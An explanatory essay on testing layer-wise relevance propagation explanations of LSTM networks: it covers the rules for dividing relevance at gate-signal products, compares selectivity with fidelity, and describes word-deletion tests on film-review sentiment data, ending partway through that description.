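# Testing layer-wise relevance explanations of LSTM networks for selectivity and fidelity

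## LSTMs, relevance propagation and the two properties under test

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) explains a single prediction of a neural network. It divides the network's output score backwards through the layers until every input has a signed number, called its relevance. Positive relevance means that the input counted towards the prediction, and negative relevance means that it counted against it. Bach and colleagues introduced LRP in 2015, and it was at first applied mostly to networks that recognise images. *Explaining Recurrent Neural Network Predictions in Sentiment Analysis* (2017) extended it to the long short-term memory network (LSTM), which reads a sequence step by step and stores information in memory cells.

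When an LSTM classifies film reviews as positive or negative, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) gives each word in a review a share of the score. It is hard to tell whether these shares can be trusted, because there are no known correct shares to compare them with. To address this problem, *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* (Arras, Arjona-Medina et al., 2019) tests selectivity, which concerns the sign and order of the shares, separately from fidelity, which concerns their size.

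### The standard LSTM

An ordinary recurrent network also reads a sequence step by step, but the error signal that trains it tends to shrink or blow up on its way back through the steps, and when it shrinks the network learns little from early inputs. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber designed the LSTM around a memory cell that can hold a value over many steps, which avoids the shrinking. The standard form leaves out the "peephole" connections that in some variants feed the cell state directly into the gates. It follows six equations:

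$$z_t = \tanh(W_z x_t + U_z y_{t-1} + b_z) \qquad \text{cell input}$$

$$i_t = \sigma(W_i x_t + U_i y_{t-1} + b_i) \qquad \text{input gate}$$

$$f_t = \sigma(W_f x_t + U_f y_{t-1} + b_f) \qquad \text{forget gate}$$

$$c_t = i_t \odot z_t + f_t \odot c_{t-1} \qquad \text{cell state}$$

$$o_t = \sigma(W_o x_t + U_o y_{t-1} + b_o) \qquad \text{output gate}$$

$$y_t = o_t \odot \tanh(c_t) \qquad \text{cell output}$$

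Here $x_t$ is the input at step $t$. For text, it is a word embedding, a list of numbers that represents the word. The matrices $W$ hold the learned weights on the current input, the matrices $U$ hold those on the previous cell output, and the vectors $b$ hold constants called biases. The sigmoid function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, tanh maps it to a value between −1 and 1, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry.

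The cell input is the new content available at the current time step. The input gate controls how much of it enters the cell, and the forget gate controls how much of the old cell state remains. The new cell state is the sum of these two amounts. The output gate controls how much of the state the cell passes to the next layer and, one step later, to its own gates and cell input. For example, suppose a cell's state is 1.0, its forget gate is 0.8, its cell input is 0.5 and its input gate is 0.9. The new state is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 1.0 = 1.25. If the output gate is 0.5, the cell output is 0.5 × tanh(1.25), or about 0.42.

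Every LSTM step performs three multiplications, each of a gate and a signal. The gate is a sigmoid value that scales the signal, which is the cell input, the old cell state, or the squashed new state. These products cause most of the difficulty in explaining an LSTM.

After the last step, a linear layer turns the final cell output into one score per class, written $f_c(x)$ for class $c$. A softmax function then converts the scores into probabilities that sum to one. Each explanation concerns one chosen class, the target class, which may differ from the one with the highest score.

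### Dividing a score backwards

The idea behind LRP is easiest to see in a linear function. For example, f = 2x₁ − x₂ outputs 2 at the point (3, 4). The first input contributes 2 × 3 = 6 and the second contributes −1 × 4 = −4, which sum to the output. In general, the contribution of input $i$ in a linear model is its weight times its value, $R_i = w_i x_i$. Samek, Arras and colleagues, in *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*, start from the same definition and note that the contributions add up to the output, depend on both the particular input and the model, and have meaningful signs.

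A deep network has no such formula from end to end, so LRP applies this kind of division one layer at a time. The same function can be written as a two-layer network in which one hidden neuron computes h₁ = x₁ − x₂ = −1, another computes h₂ = x₁ = 3, and the output is h₁ + h₂ = 2. The backward pass starts with the output neuron, whose relevance equals its score of 2, and splits that relevance into −1 for h₁ and 3 for h₂. The −1 at h₁ is then divided in proportion to the neuron's inputs, which gives 3 to x₁ and −4 to x₂, while the 3 at h₂ all goes to x₁. In total, x₁ receives 3 + 3 = 6 and x₂ receives −4, as before.

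Two equations state the bookkeeping. If $R_{j \leftarrow k}$ is the relevance that flows from neuron $k$ down to neuron $j$ in the layer below, then

$$\sum_j R_{j \leftarrow k} = R_k \qquad \text{and} \qquad R_j = \sum_k R_{j \leftarrow k}.$$

The first equation is the conservation requirement that a neuron passes down exactly as much relevance as it received. Applied at every neuron, it makes the input relevances sum to the output score. Arras and colleagues compare conservation to Kirchhoff's law for electric current, under which the current entering a junction equals the current leaving it. In practice, some relevance doesn't reach the inputs, for two reasons. A bias takes a share, which stops there because nothing lies below the bias. For example, with f = 2x₁ − x₂ + 1, the output at (3, 4) is 3, but the inputs account for only 2. The usual rule for linear layers also adds a small stabilising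 term to avoid division by nearly zero, and this term absorbs a little relevance.

Conservation fixes the total relevance but not how it is divided among the inputs. An explanation that assigned 100 to x₁ and −98 to x₂ would conserve the output of 2 and still be absurd. In an LSTM, this division is a choice wherever a gate multiplies a signal, because a product has no separate summands to show how much each factor contributed. Researchers have proposed several rules for products, which lead to very different relevances.

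### The rival methods

LRP competes with methods that rest on other definitions of a contribution.

The squared gradient method squares the derivative of the score with respect to each input. The result measures how sensitive the score is to a small change in that input and is never negative. Gradient × Input multiplies the unsquared derivative by the input's value, so its result can be positive or negative. Like LRP, both methods need one forward and one backward pass through the network.

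Occlusion sets one input to zero, runs the network again and takes the drop in the output as that input's relevance. The output can be the class score or the class probability. The two can give different relevances, because the probability also depends on the other classes' scores. A text of T words needs T extra runs, which makes occlusion slow on long inputs.

*Beyond Word Importance* (Murdoch, Liu and Yu, 2018) introduced Contextual Decomposition (CD), a method designed specifically for LSTMs. CD splits every cell state and cell output into two parts, one due to a chosen word or phrase alone and one that involves anything else. It rewrites each sigmoid and tanh as a sum of contributions, multiplies out the products between gates and signals, and assigns each resulting term to one of the two parts. Terms that mix the phrase with its surroundings go to the second part. The relevance of the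 phrase is the score that the output layer computes from the first part.

Integrated Gradients averages the gradient along a path from a reference input to the actual input, then multiplies that average by the difference between the two inputs. The choice of reference matters, and Murdoch and colleagues reported that they settled on a sequence of full stops as theirs only after long experimentation and advice from the method's creators.

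The table shows the results of the methods that are not specific to LSTMs on two small functions at the point (3, 4). Integrated Gradients uses zero as its reference.

| Method | 2x₁ − x₂ (output 2) | x₁ · x₂ (output 12) |
|---|---|---|
| Squared gradient | 4 and 1 | 16 and 9 |
| Gradient × Input | 6 and −4 | 12 and 12 |
| Occlusion (by score) | 6 and −4 | 12 and 12 |
| Integrated Gradients | 6 and −4 | 6 and 6 |
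| LRP | 6 and −4 | depends on the product rule |

All the methods except the squared gradient agree on the linear function, but they disagree on the product. Gradient × Input and occlusion assign the full 12 to each factor, so they distribute 24 units of relevance for an output of 12. Integrated Gradients splits the 12 evenly. Because an LSTM multiplies at every step, its explanations will differ between methods, and an external test is needed to choose among them.

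### Selectivity and fidelity

The term selectivity comes from a tutorial, *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (Montavon, Samek and Müller, 2017), which says that a good explanation should assign relevance to the variables with the strongest impact on the output. Its measure of selectivity comes from earlier work on images by Bach and colleagues and by Samek and colleagues, where it is called "pixel-flipping". The procedure records the score, then repeatedly removes the feature with the highest relevance and records the score again, until no features remain. The scores are plotted against the number of removals, and a small area under the curve means that the score fell early. For text, removing a word meant setting its embedding to zero. *Applications of interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging* (2024), a review of work on brain scans, restates the definition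 of selectivity for image regions and credits it to the same tutorial.

Arras and colleagues apply selectivity to LSTMs and extend it to include the sign of the relevances. They call an explanation selective if the sign and ordering of its relevances reflect what the network treats as evidence for or against the target class. Deleting the highest-ranked words should then weaken the network's prediction of that class, and deleting the lowest-ranked words should strengthen it. This test uses the relevances only to rank the words and does not check their magnitudes.

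Fidelity concerns how much relevance each input receives. The 2019 chapter treats relevance as a continuous quantity and compares it with a known answer, which requires a task whose input-output relationship the experimenter has fixed in advance, such as adding two numbers. If a network reads a sequence and returns the sum of 0.7 and −0.6, the relevances of those two entries should be in the ratio 0.7 to −0.6, and the other entries should receive none. The chapter checks this by linear correlation over many sequences. This test is slightly weaker than one for equality, because relevances half the right size would still correlate perfectly.

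An explanation can have the first property without the second. For example, a simple scorer that adds up fixed word values might assign +4 to "superb", +1 to "cast" and −3 to "wasted", giving the review "Superb cast wasted" a score of 2. Two explanations of this score might read as follows.

| | superb | cast | wasted | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual contributions | 4 | 1 | −3 | 2 |
| Explanation A | 4 | 1 | −3 | 2 |
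| Explanation B | 1.1 | 1.0 | −0.1 | 2 |

Both explanations conserve the score and rank the words in the same order with the same signs. A deletion test therefore removes "superb", "cast" and "wasted" in that order under either one. It produces the scores 2, −2, −3 and 0 both times, so it cannot distinguish A from B. But a reader of B would wrongly conclude that "cast" mattered almost as much as "superb" and that "wasted" hardly mattered.

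The scorer in this example is additive, so each input has an actual contribution to compare with the explanation. When a function multiplies its inputs, it is unclear what each input's correct contribution is. If x₁ · x₂ = 12, removing either factor reduces the output by 12, but an explanation that conserves relevance has only 12 to divide between them. Both figures are valid because the effect of removing an input and its share of the total are different quantities. A fidelity test therefore depends on how well its known answer can be justified, and the justification is strongest for sums and differences.

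Many authors use "faithfulness" for both selectivity and fidelity. Samek and colleagues link it to how much perturbing the relevant features damages the prediction, which is close to selectivity. Arras, Osman and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations*, use it for how closely an explanation matches known numbers in an arithmetic task, which is fidelity. A method might do well on one and badly on the other, so a claim that it is faithful is ambiguous unless it specifies which property was tested.

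### Plausibility, and another meaning of fidelity

Neither property measures plausibility, which Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, defines as how coherent and understandable an explanation appears to humans. Sun warns that a readable and persuasive explanation may still misrepresent how the model reached its decision. In the film-review example, most readers would immediately accept −3 for "wasted", even if the word had no effect on the scorer's output. That error would be harder to catch than an odd one because the score looks plausible.

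"Fidelity" also has another established meaning that can cause confusion here. Some explanation methods, of which LIME is the best known, fit a simple model to the complex model's behaviour around a given input and then read the explanation off the simple model. Work on these methods often uses "fidelity" for how closely the simple model's outputs match the original's. But the outputs can match even when the inputs contribute differently. Suppose that x₁ and x₂ are equal in all available data, that the original model computes 2x₁, and that the simple model computes x₁ + x₂. The two models agree on every case in the data, but at (3, 3) the original's output of 6 comes entirely from x₁, while the simple model's comes equally from x₁ and x₂.

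A related difficulty affects tests that judge explanations of one model against a second model. Murdoch and colleagues compared word scores from an LSTM with the coefficients of a separately trained logistic regression, because they considered such coefficients a gold standard when the regression predicts well. In their workshop paper, Arras and colleagues object that the regression ignores word order and context, which an LSTM can take into account. An accurate explanation of the LSTM might therefore disagree with the regression where the LSTM uses order or context.

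### Errors of the model and errors of the explanation

When an explanation looks strange, the method may have assigned relevance wrongly, or it may have correctly described a model that relies on something strange.

A well-known case of the second kind comes from image recognition. Lapuschkin and colleagues compared two classifiers that recognised horses about equally well on a standard set of photographs. According to Montavon and colleagues, the explanations for a deep neural network highlighted the contour of the horse, while those for an older Fisher vector model mostly highlighted a copyright tag that appeared on many of the horse pictures. The second set of explanations was implausible, but the classifier did depend on the tag, and an explanation that highlighted the horse would have hidden this fault. Researchers call such models "Clever Hans" predictors, after a horse that seemed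 to do arithmetic but was really following its questioner's body language.

Some cases in text are harder to judge. Murdoch and colleagues found that earlier methods scored "favorite" as neutral or strongly negative in the phrase "used to be my favorite", and they counted this against those methods because the word on its own is clearly positive. They may be right, but "used to be" could also have changed the word's effect, so that "favorite" pushed the LSTM towards a negative verdict. A negative relevance would then be accurate, and the heatmap alone cannot show which is the case.

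A benchmark of human judgements cannot show whether a low score is due to the explanation method or the network. Arras and colleagues give this as their reason for testing fidelity on a synthetic task. If a network adds two numbers almost without error, and an explanation assigns much of the relevance to entries that play no part in the sum, the explanation is more likely to be at fault than the network. This is not certain, because an accurate output does not show how the network computed it. Two LSTMs can return the same sum while one keeps the numbers in its signals and the other keeps part of them in its gates, and an explanation method that suits the first may misdescribe the second.

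## What the propagation rules imply for relevance in an LSTM

LRP's rules determine how much of an LSTM's output score goes to its gates and how much to its signals. In their 2019 chapter, Arras and colleagues break the forward pass into three kinds of computation that each need a rule: weighted sums, products of a gate and a signal, and the accumulation of content in the cell state. The sigmoid and tanh functions need no rule because LRP passes the relevance of their output unchanged to their input.

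### The epsilon rule for linear layers

A neuron $k$ in a linear layer computes $z_k = \sum_j a_j w_{jk} + b_k$, where $a_j$ is the activation of neuron $j$ in the layer below, $w_{jk}$ is the weight between the two and $b_k$ is the bias. The epsilon rule divides the neuron's relevance in proportion to the terms of this sum:

$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{a_j w_{jk}}{z_k + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(z_k)} \, R_k$$

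The stabiliser $\epsilon$, a small positive number, matters when positive and negative terms nearly cancel. Suppose a neuron with relevance 1 adds 3.0 and −2.9 to get 0.1. Without a stabiliser, its inputs receive relevance of 30 and −29. With $\epsilon$ = 0.1 the denominator doubles, so the inputs receive 15 and −14.5, and half of the relevance disappears. Arras and colleagues add that a large stabiliser tends to keep only the most salient factors of an explanation. For most of their LRP runs on film reviews they chose 0.001, which would change the relevance in this example only slightly, to about 29.7 and −28.7.

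The rule treats the bias as the weight of an extra neuron whose activation is always 1. *Explaining Recurrent Neural Network Predictions in Sentiment Analysis* lets the user either leave this neuron's share of the relevance with the bias or spread it evenly over the neurons below, so that the layer conserves relevance exactly. For example, a neuron might add 3 and 1 to a bias of −2 and have a relevance equal to its sum, 2. If the bias keeps its share, the inputs receive 3 and 1. If the rule spreads the −2 over them, they receive 2 and 0. These relevances add up to 2, but an input that raised the sum by 1 looks irrelevant. The 2017 experiments let the biases keep their share by default.

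### Four rules for products

The epsilon rule applies only to sums, so researchers have proposed four other rules for dividing the relevance $R_p$ of a product. In the table, $g$ is the gate's value after its sigmoid and $s$ is the signal's value. The last column shows the result of each rule for a gate of 0.8, a signal of −0.5 and a relevance of 1.

| Rule | Relevance of the gate | Relevance of the signal | Example (gate, signal) |
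|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-all | $0$ | $R_p$ | 0, 1 |
| LRP-half | $0.5\,R_p$ | $0.5\,R_p$ | 0.5, 0.5 |
| LRP-abs | $\frac{\lvert g \rvert}{\lvert g \rvert + \lvert s \rvert} R_p$ | $\frac{\lvert s \rvert}{\lvert g \rvert + \lvert s \rvert} R_p$ | 0.62, 0.38 |
| LRP-prop | $\frac{g}{g + s} R_p$ | $\frac{s}{g + s} R_p$ | 2.67, −1.67 |

LRP-all comes from the 2017 paper on sentiment analysis. Arras and colleagues credit LRP-prop to work on machine translation by Ding and colleagues and to work on reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards, by Arjona-Medina and colleagues. Arjona-Medina and colleagues also proposed LRP-half. LRP-abs is a variant of LRP-prop that Arras and colleagues added to their comparisons.

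All four rules conserve relevance, so conservation gives no reason to prefer one of them. But LRP-prop has an obvious defect. It divides by $g + s$, which the LSTM never computes and which is close to zero whenever a negative signal is about as large in magnitude as its gate. With the gate at 0.8 and the signal at −0.79, the gate's share of the relevance is 80 and the signal's is −79. If the signal moves to −0.81, the shares become −80 and 81. Both relevances change sign, although the product of gate and signal changes only from −0.632 to −0.648.

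A stabiliser can limit these swings, but it has to be large. Arras and colleagues tried seven values between 0.001 and 1.0 for LRP-prop and chose 0.2, the lowest that kept the computation numerically stable. In the example from the table, a stabiliser of 0.2 changes the shares from 2.67 and −1.67 to 1.6 and −1.0. These add up to 0.6, so a single product has lost 40% of its relevance.

LRP-abs avoids this instability because both of its shares lie between 0 and 1, but it compares two quantities with different roles, the gate and the signal. When the gate is practically 1 and the signal is 0.1, the gate leaves the signal practically unchanged, yet LRP-abs assigns the gate 91% of the relevance and LRP-half assigns it 50%.

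The epsilon rule passes relevance that reaches a gate on to the gate's inputs, which are the current word, the previous cell output and the bias. At a forget gate, this moves relevance for old content to whatever word comes next. Suppose a cell holds a value for ten steps while every forget gate stays practically at 1 and nothing new enters. The forward pass leaves the value intact, but under LRP-half the old cell state keeps only half of the relevance at each step. After ten steps back, about 0.1% remains on the direct path along the cell state, and the rest has gone to the inputs and biases of the forget gates. LRP-all leaves all the relevance with the stored value. This may help explain why LRP-all did much better than the other three rules when Arras and colleagues deleted words from film reviews.

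The case for LRP-all was at first an intuition about what gates do. According to the chapter, the inventors of the LSTM meant gates to control the flow of information, not to be information themselves. *Explaining Recurrent Neural Network Predictions in Sentiment Analysis* adds that a gate still affects the result even though its own relevance is zero. If a sum adds two products whose signals are both 1 and whose gates are 0.9 and 0.1, the epsilon rule gives the products relevances in the ratio 9 to 1. LRP-all then passes these relevances on to the signals, so the gates determine how much each signal receives.

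The papers use the letter $z$ for different quantities, so anyone implementing these rules from them should check which one is meant. In the 2017 paper, and in the workshop paper by Arras and colleagues, $z_g$ and $z_s$ are the gate and the signal after activation, as $g$ and $s$ are here. In the 2019 chapter, $z_g$ and $z_s$ are the values before activation in the description of the propagation, but $z$ in the LSTM equations is the cell input after its tanh. For example, a gate of 0.8 has a value of 1.39 before the sigmoid, and a signal of −0.5 has a value of −0.55 before the tanh. With the values before activation, LRP-prop would assign 1.66 to the gate and −0.66 to the signal, instead of 2.67 and −1.67.

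### The deep Taylor argument for LRP-all

Arras and colleagues support the intuition with a derivation based on deep Taylor decomposition. This framework treats a neuron's relevance as a function of the values below it and divides that relevance among them with a Taylor expansion. The expansion approximates the function near a chosen point by its value there plus a first-order term for each variable, equal to the slope times the distance moved. The chosen point is a root, where the function is zero, so the constant vanishes and the first-order terms become the relevances of the variables.

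The exact relevance function of an LSTM product is too complicated for this, so Arras and colleagues replace it with a simpler model. If $z_g$ and $z_s$ are the values of the gate and the signal before activation, the model is

$$\hat{R}_p(z_g, z_s) = \sigma(z_g) \cdot \tanh(z_s) \cdot \kappa$$

where $\kappa$ is the relevance per unit of the product's value, which they treat as constant. The sigmoid is never zero, so the model is zero only where $\tanh(z_s) = 0$, which means $z_s = 0$. The root nearest to the actual point leaves the gate where it is and moves only the signal, to $(z_g, 0)$. Writing a root as $(\tilde{z}_g, \tilde{z}_s)$, the two first-order terms are

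$$R_g = \sigma'(\tilde{z}_g) \cdot \tanh(\tilde{z}_s) \cdot \kappa \cdot (z_g - \tilde{z}_g) = 0$$

$$R_s = \sigma(\tilde{z}_g) \cdot \tanh'(\tilde{z}_s) \cdot \kappa \cdot (z_s - \tilde{z}_s) = \sigma(z_g) \cdot z_s \cdot \kappa$$

The gate's term contains $\tanh(0)$, so it is zero at every root, and all the first-order relevance goes to the signal, as in LRP-all. None of the other three rules follows from this expansion.

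One weakness of the argument is the tanh. The signal's first-order term contains $z_s$, whereas the relevance that the rule has to distribute contains $\tanh(z_s)$. For small signals the two are almost equal. In the example with a signal of −0.5, the first-order term is only 10% too large. At $z_s$ = 2, however, the tanh is only 0.96, so the first-order term is about twice the true value. For a strongly saturated signal, the expansion therefore explains why the gate receives nothing, but it does not produce the amount that LRP-all gives to the signal. Arras and colleagues note that the mismatch disappears if the network replaces the tanh with the identity function or a rectified linear unit (ReLU), which passes on positive values and sets negative ones to zero. The product of the forget gate and the old cell state does not have this problem, because the old state enters it without a tanh.

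Treating $\kappa$ as constant is a more serious assumption. It is reasonable when the relevance from the layer above has the product's value as a factor, as it does under the epsilon rule. But the remaining factor also depends on the product. In an LSTM, a change in the cell state changes the cell output, which changes the gates at the next step and everything computed from them. The expansion compares the actual signal with a signal of zero, and $\kappa$ may change over that distance. The approximation is safest for small signals, which are close to the root.

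The argument also depends on the sigmoid never reaching zero. A gate with a value of −5 before the sigmoid has a value of 0.007 after it, so it is effectively shut, but this is still not a root. If the gate function could reach exactly zero, there would also be roots where the gate is shut. Expanding around one of these roots would assign the first-order relevance to the gate and none to the signal. The derivation is therefore a good reason to use LRP-all in the standard LSTM, but it does not prove that gates carry no evidence.

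It is also of little use where a network multiplies two signals. For $x_1 \cdot x_2$ at the point (3, 4), the nearest root sets $x_1$ to zero, so $x_1$ receives all 12 units of relevance. If $x_1$ rose to 4.1, the nearest root would set $x_2$ to zero instead, and $x_2$ would receive all the relevance. Splitting the relevance equally is easier to defend.

In a standard LSTM, the practical risk is that LRP-all gives no relevance to an input that acts only through a gate. Suppose that a cell stores 1.0 when the network reads "good", and that the next word, "hardly", adds nothing to the cell but lowers the forget gate from 1 to 0.2. The final state is then 0.2. LRP-all assigns 0.2 to "good" and nothing to "hardly", which conserves the output but leaves out the effect of "hardly". Occlusion would assign −0.8 to "hardly", because the state would have been 1.0 without it.

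A real LSTM also feeds each word into the cell input, so how often this happens in trained networks has to be measured. The heatmaps in *Explaining Recurrent Neural Network Predictions in Sentiment Analysis* suggest that LRP-all sometimes captures negation. When the target class was "very negative", words such as "not" had negative relevance before "horrible" and positive relevance before "good" or "funny". These were selected examples from a single network, so they do not establish how reliably LRP-all captures negation.

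### Relevance in the accumulating cell state

The cell state combines products with sums, and repeats the combination at every step. If $p_t = i_t z_t$ is the content that enters a cell at step $t$, where $z_t$ is once more the cell input, the state is

$$c_t = f_t\, c_{t-1} + p_t$$

Arras and colleagues trace relevance backwards through this equation, with the epsilon rule (without a stabiliser) for the sum and LRP-all for the product. Let $\kappa$ be the relevance of the final state $c_T$ divided by its value. The content that entered at the last step receives $p_T\,\kappa$, and the previous state receives $f_T\, c_{T-1}\,\kappa$. The same division applies to the previous state, and so on. Content that entered $n$ steps before the end receives

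$$R(p_{T-n}) = \left(f_T \, f_{T-1} \cdots f_{T-n+1}\right) \cdot p_{T-n} \cdot \kappa$$

For example, if the forget gate is always 0.5 and 0.4, 0.2 and 0.6 are added to the cell in turn, its state is 0.4 after the first step, 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.4 after the second and 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.6 = 0.8 after the third. If the relevance of the final state is also 0.8, then $\kappa$ is 1. The third addition then receives a relevance of 0.6, the second 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 and the first 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.1, although the first addition was twice as large as the second.

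In the formula, the sign of a time step's relevance depends on the sign of $\kappa$ and on whether the step added to the state or subtracted from it. The size depends on how much entered the state at that step and on every forget gate since then. The product of the gates shrinks quickly unless they are very close to 1. Content that entered 20 steps before the end keeps 12% of its original weight if every forget gate is 0.9, and 82% if every gate is 0.99.

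This decay matches the forward pass, which multiplies the stored content by the same gates. If 12% of an early word's content is left in the final state, a share based on that 12% correctly describes what the cell holds. An explanation without the decay would credit the word with content that the network had discarded. Arras and colleagues describe the decay as a problem, because only the most recent steps would receive much relevance. But an LSTM that needs early evidence can learn to keep its forget gates near 1, which largely removes the decay from both the stored content and the relevances.

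The complaint makes more sense as a criticism of the network. In some applications, the user wants to know which early event led to a late outcome, and an LSTM that forgets is poorly suited to that. In the chapter, Arras and colleagues therefore change the LSTM. They fix the forget gate at 1, so that the cell only accumulates. They also make the cell input positive, which prevents positive and negative additions from cancelling, and give it a negative bias so that the memory does not fill up too quickly. The current input reaches the cell only through the cell input, and the gates see only earlier cell outputs. An even simpler variant has no gates. Arras and colleagues believe that such reduced networks can solve many of the same problems about as well. Their relevances are easier to trace, but they explain the modified network, not a standard LSTM that someone has already trained. Also,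 if the positive cell input comes from a sigmoid, its product with the input gate is never zero, so the deep Taylor argument for LRP-all no longer has a root to start from.

The derivation assumes that the content entering at each step depends only on the current input, but in a standard LSTM the cell input also depends on the previous cell output through the matrix $U_z$. Some of the relevance of a late addition therefore flows back to earlier steps through $U_z$. In the example above, suppose that a quarter of the third cell input, before its tanh, came from the previous cell output, and that the earlier additions came only from their current inputs. Of the 0.6 that belongs to the third addition, 0.15 then goes back to the second cell state, which divides it equally between the first two additions. The inputs at the three steps receive 0.175, 0.175 and 0.45 instead of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.6.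 The formula can thus overstate how much relevance falls on recent steps, though a full LRP computation on a standard LSTM avoids this error because it includes the recurrent links.

### When LRP equals Gradient × Input

LRP and Gradient × Input give the same result for feed-forward networks with ReLU activations when LRP uses the epsilon rule with no stabiliser, a version known as LRP-0 (Xiong, Schnake and colleagues, 2026).

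The reason becomes visible if each relevance is written as an activation multiplied by a relevance per unit, $R_j = a_j \kappa_j$. The epsilon rule without a stabiliser then becomes

$$\kappa_j = \sum_k w_{jk} \cdot \frac{a_k}{z_k} \cdot \kappa_k$$

Backpropagation computes gradients by the same formula, but uses the slope of the activation function in place of LRP's ratio $a_k / z_k$. For a ReLU, the slope and the ratio are both 1 when the input is positive and both 0 when it is negative. The values of $\kappa$ are therefore the gradients, and the relevance of an input is its gradient multiplied by its value.

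The equivalence fails in an LSTM at the tanh and at the products. The tanh's slope differs from its ratio of output to input. At $z$ = 2 the ratio is 0.48 but the slope is only 0.07, so Gradient × Input gives a saturated signal far less weight than LRP does. At a product, Gradient × Input gives each factor the full amount, as in the earlier example of $x_1 \cdot x_2$, whereas LRP-all gives all of it to the signal and none to the gate.

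The function $x \cdot \sigma(x)$, in which one input $x$ is the signal and also controls the gate, shows the effect of the product on its own. At $x = 2$ the output is 1.76. LRP-all assigns all of it to $x$ through the signal. Gradient × Input gives 2.18, because it also counts the effect of $x$ on the gate. Its relevances add up to the gradient multiplied by the input, which can be larger or smaller than the output, as Arras and colleagues explain in their workshop paper.

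The formula for $\kappa$ also shows that LRP-all without a stabiliser equals Gradient × Input on a simplified copy of the LSTM, in which every gate keeps the value it had for this text and every tanh multiplies its input by a fixed ratio. The copy is linear, so the contribution of each input is unambiguous. It gives the same output as the original on this text, but changing a word no longer changes its gates. LRP-all should therefore be most accurate for LSTMs that carry evidence in their signals and whose gates behave in much the same way whatever the evidence is.

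### Other methods under the name LRP

LRP can handle the products in an LSTM in more than one way, so two papers that report LRP results on an LSTM may have used different methods. According to Arras and colleagues, a 2018 comparison of explanation methods by Ancona and colleagues used ordinary gradient backpropagation to pass relevance through the products. Both factors of a product then receive its full relevance, so the total doubles at every product. If a value stays in a cell for ten steps with the forget gates near 1, this would add about ten extra copies of its relevance, one at each forget gate.

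Arras and colleagues judge the results of this comparison inconclusive for LRP on recurrent networks. They have an interest in the matter because they proposed a competing rule, but their objection rests on arithmetic. Conservation is part of the definition of LRP, and plain gradients break it wherever an LSTM multiplies. The results of Ancona and colleagues may still be informative about the hybrid method they used.

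Razzaq and Zhao (2025), in *A Novel Multimodal RUL Framework for Remaining Useful Life Estimation*, depart much further from the rules above. Their network estimates from vibration recordings how long a rolling-element bearing will last, and it contains three LSTM layers. They state that a detailed backward pass through an LSTM is beyond the scope of their research, and use a shortcut under the label LRP-0. If $w_{fh}$ is the weight from input feature $f$ to hidden unit $h$, the relevance of the feature is

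$$R_f = \sum_h \frac{|w_{fh}|}{\sum_{f'} |w_{f'h}|} \, R_h$$

This formula conserves relevance, but it contains no activations, gates or recurrent weights. It has one weight for each pair of feature and unit, although a standard LSTM has four. The weights are the same for every recording, so each hidden unit always divides its relevance among the features in the same proportions. For a unit with weights of 2 and −1 and inputs of 0 and 5, the ordinary LRP-0 rule assigns all the relevance to the second input, because the first contributes nothing to the sum. This formula assigns two thirds of it to the first. It also cannot trace relevance to earlier time steps through the cell state.

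Razzaq and Zhao write that their LRP explanations support the trustworthiness of the whole framework. They use other rules for the network's other components, so the shortcut does not necessarily invalidate the entire explanation. But the shortcut formula does not use what the LSTM computed, so experiments that favour LRP-all on a standard LSTM provide no evidence for it.

More recent work has tried to put the choice of rules into a common form. *Normalized Relevance Measure as a Unifying Framework* (Xiong, Schnake and colleagues, 2026) defines relevance for paths that run through a network from an input neuron to an output neuron, with one neuron in each layer. As with probabilities, the relevances of all paths add up to 1, and the relevance of a set of neurons is the sum over all the paths that pass through it, but relevances can be negative. The framework includes recurrent networks by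 first unfolding them in time into feed-forward ones. The normalisation makes relevances comparable between layers and excludes rules that create extra relevance at a product.

In the framework, the user sets a coefficient for each connection. Where a layer adds its inputs, the coefficients are usually all 1. Where it multiplies a gate by a signal, the example given is LRP-all, with a coefficient of 0 for the gate and 1 for the signal. Xiong and colleagues make the same choice for a complete LSTM cell in their paper on temporal graphs, to illustrate how to build a large network from modules. Their experiments use networks with gated recurrent units, which have fewer gates than LSTMs, and every version of their own method uses LRP-all for the products. The experiments therefore do not compare it with the other three rules. Both papers rely on the 2017 rule to divide relevance between gate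 and signal, and neither derives it anew.

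## Selectivity tested by deleting words from film reviews

The theoretical case for LRP-all rests on how gates work in general, so it cannot show whether the rule identifies the words that a particular trained LSTM relies on. Arras and colleagues tested this by deleting words from film reviews and recording how the network's predictions changed. They first ran the test in *Explaining Recurrent Neural Network Predictions in Sentiment Analysis*, then repeated it with more explanation methods in their workshop paper and the 2019 chapter. All three papers use the same network and sentences.

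### The network and the sentences

The sentences come from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of 11,855 sentences from film reviews. Every sentence, and every phrase within it, has one of five labels, from very negative through neutral to very positive. The training set contains 8,544 sentences, the validation set 1,101 and the test set 2,210.

The network is a bidirectional LSTM that Li, Chen and colleagues (2015) trained and made available in *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP*. It has two standard LSTMs, one reading the words in order and the other in reverse, and a linear layer that turns their final outputs into five class scores. Each word embedding has 60 dimensions, and the hidden layer has 60 units. LRP gives a relevance to each embedding dimension, and a word's relevance is the sum of these 60 values.

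This network chooses the right label out of five for 46.3% of the test sentences. When it only has to tell positive sentences from negative ones, with neutral sentences left out, it is right 82.9% of the time. Li and colleagues reported 48.8% and 87.8% for their bidirectional LSTM, so the copy that Arras and colleagues tested is somewhat less accurate than the published version.

The deletion tests use only the 1,849 test sentences with at least ten words, so at least half of each sentence is left even after five deletions.

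### Why the test has two halves

Arras and colleagues compute the relevance of every word, using the sentence's true class as the target class. They delete words in order of decreasing relevance from sentences the network classifies correctly, and in order of increasing relevance from sentences it misclassifies. The network then classifies the shortened sentences again, and they measure the effect of the deletions by its accuracy.

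By construction, accuracy starts at 100% in the first group and at 0% in the second. If an explanation is selective, deleting words should quickly lower accuracy in the first group and quickly raise it in the second. The relevances are always computed on the complete sentence, so the original ranking is used for all the deletions.

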